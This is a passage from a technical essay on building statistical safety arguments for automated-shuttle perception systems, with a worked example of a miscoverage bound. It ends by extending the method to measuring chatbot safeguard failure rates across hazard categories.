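| (a) Every deployed cell has calibration data | Counts for full cells, compared with a field log | Field cases in empty cells or outside the list | Share of field cases without a matching cell that has data |
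| (b) The deployment frequencies are known, limited or not needed | An independent field log, an enforced operating limit, or a separate threshold per cell | A cell's share moves outside its limits | Running counts per cell |
| (c) Cases inside each cell are alike in the catalogue and the field | Random labelled field cases from each cell | More misses in the field than the catalogue's rate can explain | Regular labelled samples |
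| (d) Claims (a) to (c) hold for this system over the stated period | Data from the same software release, route and season | A new release, a changed route or the end of the period | Change records and an expiry date |

The first three claims correspond to separate terms in one bound. Let u be the share of deployed cases in cells without data, and let d_k be the increase in cell k's miscoverage from the catalogue to the field. Then

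miscoverage in deployment ≤ [sum over k of q_k × (r_k + d_k)] + u

where the sum includes only the cells with data. Claim (a) limits u, claim (b) limits the q_k, and claim (c) limits the d_k. The u term treats every case without data as a miss.

Developers can put these claims into an existing form of safety argument. An annex to a 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 describes "assurance claim points", which mark where an argument needs extra support. The annex gives examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. The step from the catalogue's results to the deployment is an inference, so developers can attach all four claims to it.

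DGITM's rules for reviewing intersection crossings contain several useful defeaters. After a vehicle's approval, the analysis needs another review if the route has a significantly different density of intersections, different speeds, different types of road user, or new obstructions to visibility. A change in density affects claim (b), because it changes how often crossings occur. The other three change what a crossing is like, so they affect claim (c) unless the list of cells already distinguishes them.

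For claim (d), the developer also needs to know when her own specification has changed. ASAM lists this among the uses of its OpenODD language. A data scientist compares two versions of an ODD to find which scenarios are new and which are gone. The US safety standard UL 4600 calls the measures in the last column of the table safety performance indicators. Such a measure is useful only if the developer decides in advance what value would make her withdraw the claim.

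### A sample argument

Suppose a shuttle service will run from April to September with a threshold of 1.8 metres and one prediction per trip. The operator ran a pilot with the same software on the same route in the same months of the previous year. It recorded 2,000 trips: 1,400 on dry days, 300 on dry nights, 240 on wet days and 60 on wet nights. The developer also has a catalogue with 400 test cases in each cell. Her safety case could contain this argument:

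The top claim is that this software release will miss the true distance on at most 10 per cent of trips on this route from April to September.

- **(a) Cells.** The catalogue has data for all four cells. Every pilot trip fell in one of them, so at most 0.23 per cent of trips should fall outside the list.
- **(b) Frequencies.** Dry days made up 70 per cent of pilot trips, and the argument assumes at least 50 per cent. The operator will suspend trips on wet nights whenever they would exceed 5 per cent of all trips in the period.
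- **(c) Contents.** The developer labelled 200 random pilot trips in each of the three common cells. She found 2 misses on dry days, 8 on dry nights and 10 on wet days, which gives upper limits of 4.1, 8.5 and 9.8 per cent. For wet nights she relies on the catalogue, where the system missed the truth in 120 of 400 cases. To allow for harder conditions on the road, she assumes a limit of 60 per cent.
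- **(d) System and period.** The argument expires at the end of September, or earlier if the software or route changes.

**Calculation.** In the worst permitted mix, half of trips are on dry days, 5 per cent are on wet nights and the rest are on wet days. Miscoverage is then at most

0.50 × 4.1 + 0.45 × 9.8 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.23 = 9.7 per cent

The last term allows for trips outside the list. Each of the four statistical limits (one for the share of unlisted trips and three for the miss rates) has at most a 1 per cent chance of being too low, so all four hold with at least 96 per cent confidence. This figure assumes that trips are independent, and it doesn't cover the risk that the coming summer differs from the last or that wet nights are even harder than the developer assumed.

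A rainy summer could invalidate the argument. If fewer than about 45 per cent of trips took place on dry days, the worst case would exceed 10 per cent. The operator would see this in the running counts and could reduce the service or ask the developer for a new calculation.

The 5 per cent cap on wet nights also makes the uncertainty about their contents tolerable, because even a 60 per cent miss rate on those trips would add only 3 percentage points to the overall miss rate. For the recovery service, where wet nights make up half of trips, the same assumption would add 30 points, so that service would need many labelled wet nights from the field or a higher threshold.

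The catalogue supplies the 400 wet nights, which would have taken more than 13,000 pilot trips to collect. The limits on the mix do not depend on the catalogue's scenario coverage.

The operator can check claim (c) during the season by labelling 50 random trips a month and investigating if five or more are misses. If the average miss rate stays at 2.8 per cent, as in the pilot, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 per cent each month. If the rate rises to 12 per cent, the check has about a 73 per cent chance of detecting it in the first month.

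### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems such as chatbots have no agreed list of operating conditions comparable to road type, weather and lighting. Their test suites are often organised by hazard, such as weapons or fraud. Suppose a suite has 200 prompts in each of five hazard categories, and the safeguards fail on 1, 2, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of them. The average failure rate across the suite is 4 per cent, which matches the rate in use if users divide their harmful requests equally among the categories. If 80 per cent of harmful requests fall in the last category and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, the rate in use is 8.5 per cent.

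The same four claims apply to a chatbot, but each is harder to support. ASAM treats the completeness of an ODD as relative to a chosen reference, because nobody can specify every aspect of an open environment in advance. A chatbot developer can similarly claim to have covered a named list of hazards, but not every possible use. The developer could use logs to measure how often each kind of request occurs, but these frequencies depend on the safeguards, because users who discover a weakness may exploit it repeatedly. Real users may also phrase requests differently from the test writers, which would weaken claim (c). An average failure rate is a poor criterion for hazards where a single failure could be catastrophic. A fixed requirement for the system's response, like the one in the French guidance for rare but critical scenarios, would suit these hazards better.
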